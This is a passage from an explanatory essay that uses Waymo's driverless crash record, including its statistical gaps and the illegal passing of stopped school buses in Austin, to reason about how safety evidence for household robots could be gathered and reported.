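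The record also has gaps. It covers ordinary streets, but 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied happened on interstates and freeways. It pools many versions of Waymo's software, so a recent version could be worse than average without this showing in the total. It also doesn't cover other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that firms have to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Without mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. That can show whether an unusual share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its cars crash often.

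Waymo doesn't report deaths separately yet because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in the death rate. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

The rule of three gives a quick check on the figures for single cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Austin and Atlanta. In Austin, no such crashes in 21.1 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.14 per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, none in 8.6 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate of serious-injury crashes than that of human drivers.

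### School buses

In the United States, drivers have to stop when a school bus stops to let children on or off. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped buses at least 19 times, including some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software that December.

A crash rate can't reveal this kind of fault until a car hits someone, and may not even then. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, always drives past it, and injures a child on one pass in 10,000. This would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, a change far too small to notice. Parents would still be right to find driving past stopped school buses unacceptable, and the maker could predict exactly when the car would do it.

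People found the problem by watching the buses. The equivalent for a household robot would be to record how often it breaks specific rules, such as leaving a knife within a child's reach, even when nobody gets hurt. Rule violations happen much more often than injuries, so a maker can measure them in a much shorter trial, but only for rules that somebody has already thought of.

An average can also hide a higher risk to one group. The IIHS study mentions a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries and prompting a federal investigation. One crash barely affects the overall rate. But if a robot made most people safer and put children at greater risk, the overall rate of harm could still fall, so a regulator would need separate figures for children.

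### Collecting similar evidence in homes

The number of hours is probably not the main obstacle. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 11 million hours at an average of 25 mph. Ten thousand household robots working three hours a day would log about as many in a year.

Those hours would be weaker evidence of safety for a robot that clears tables, however, because driving is unusually dangerous. At the same speed, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to one injury crash in about 10,600 hours, so a driverless car can show a large improvement on that rate fairly quickly. Clearing a table by hand presumably injures people much less often, so a robot would need a longer record to show that it matches that lower rate.

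Nobody knows what that lower rate is. Police record car crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, but no one counts the hours people spend clearing tables or the burns they get while doing it. Without a benchmark, a maker could report its robot's injury rate but couldn't say whether the robot had made the home safer.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could give robots to half of a large group of households and compare all serious injuries at home over a year. They wouldn't have to decide whether the robot caused each injury, so they would count injuries from a double dose of tablets as well as those from a blow by the robot's arm. Suppose one household in 50 normally has a serious injury each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, the researchers would need about 4,000 households in each half. For a 20% increase, they would need about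 22,000.

Makers would also have to report harm consistently. A Waymo car's sensors record each collision, and federal rules require the company to report it. But a robot may not detect that a resident has burned her mouth or taken her tablets twice, and she may not connect either with the robot. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require driverless-car companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, with standard codes for injuries. A similar scheme for robots could cover hours of use, software version, whether a remote operator was in control and who was in the room. Reporting who was in the room would require recording people at home, which many residents would reasonably refuse.

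All this evidence would come only after robots were in people's homes. Waymo describes its crash figures as retrospective and says it relies on a safety case to decide whether new software is ready for the road. It also expanded gradually, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. A robot maker could also start small, with a few hundred homes and tight operating limits, but the first families would have to rely on force limits, proofs and bench tests. If 300 robots each worked two hours a day for a year without hurting anyone, those 219,000 hours would show only that the injury rate was probably below one in 73,000 hours, or about one injury a year for every 100 robots.
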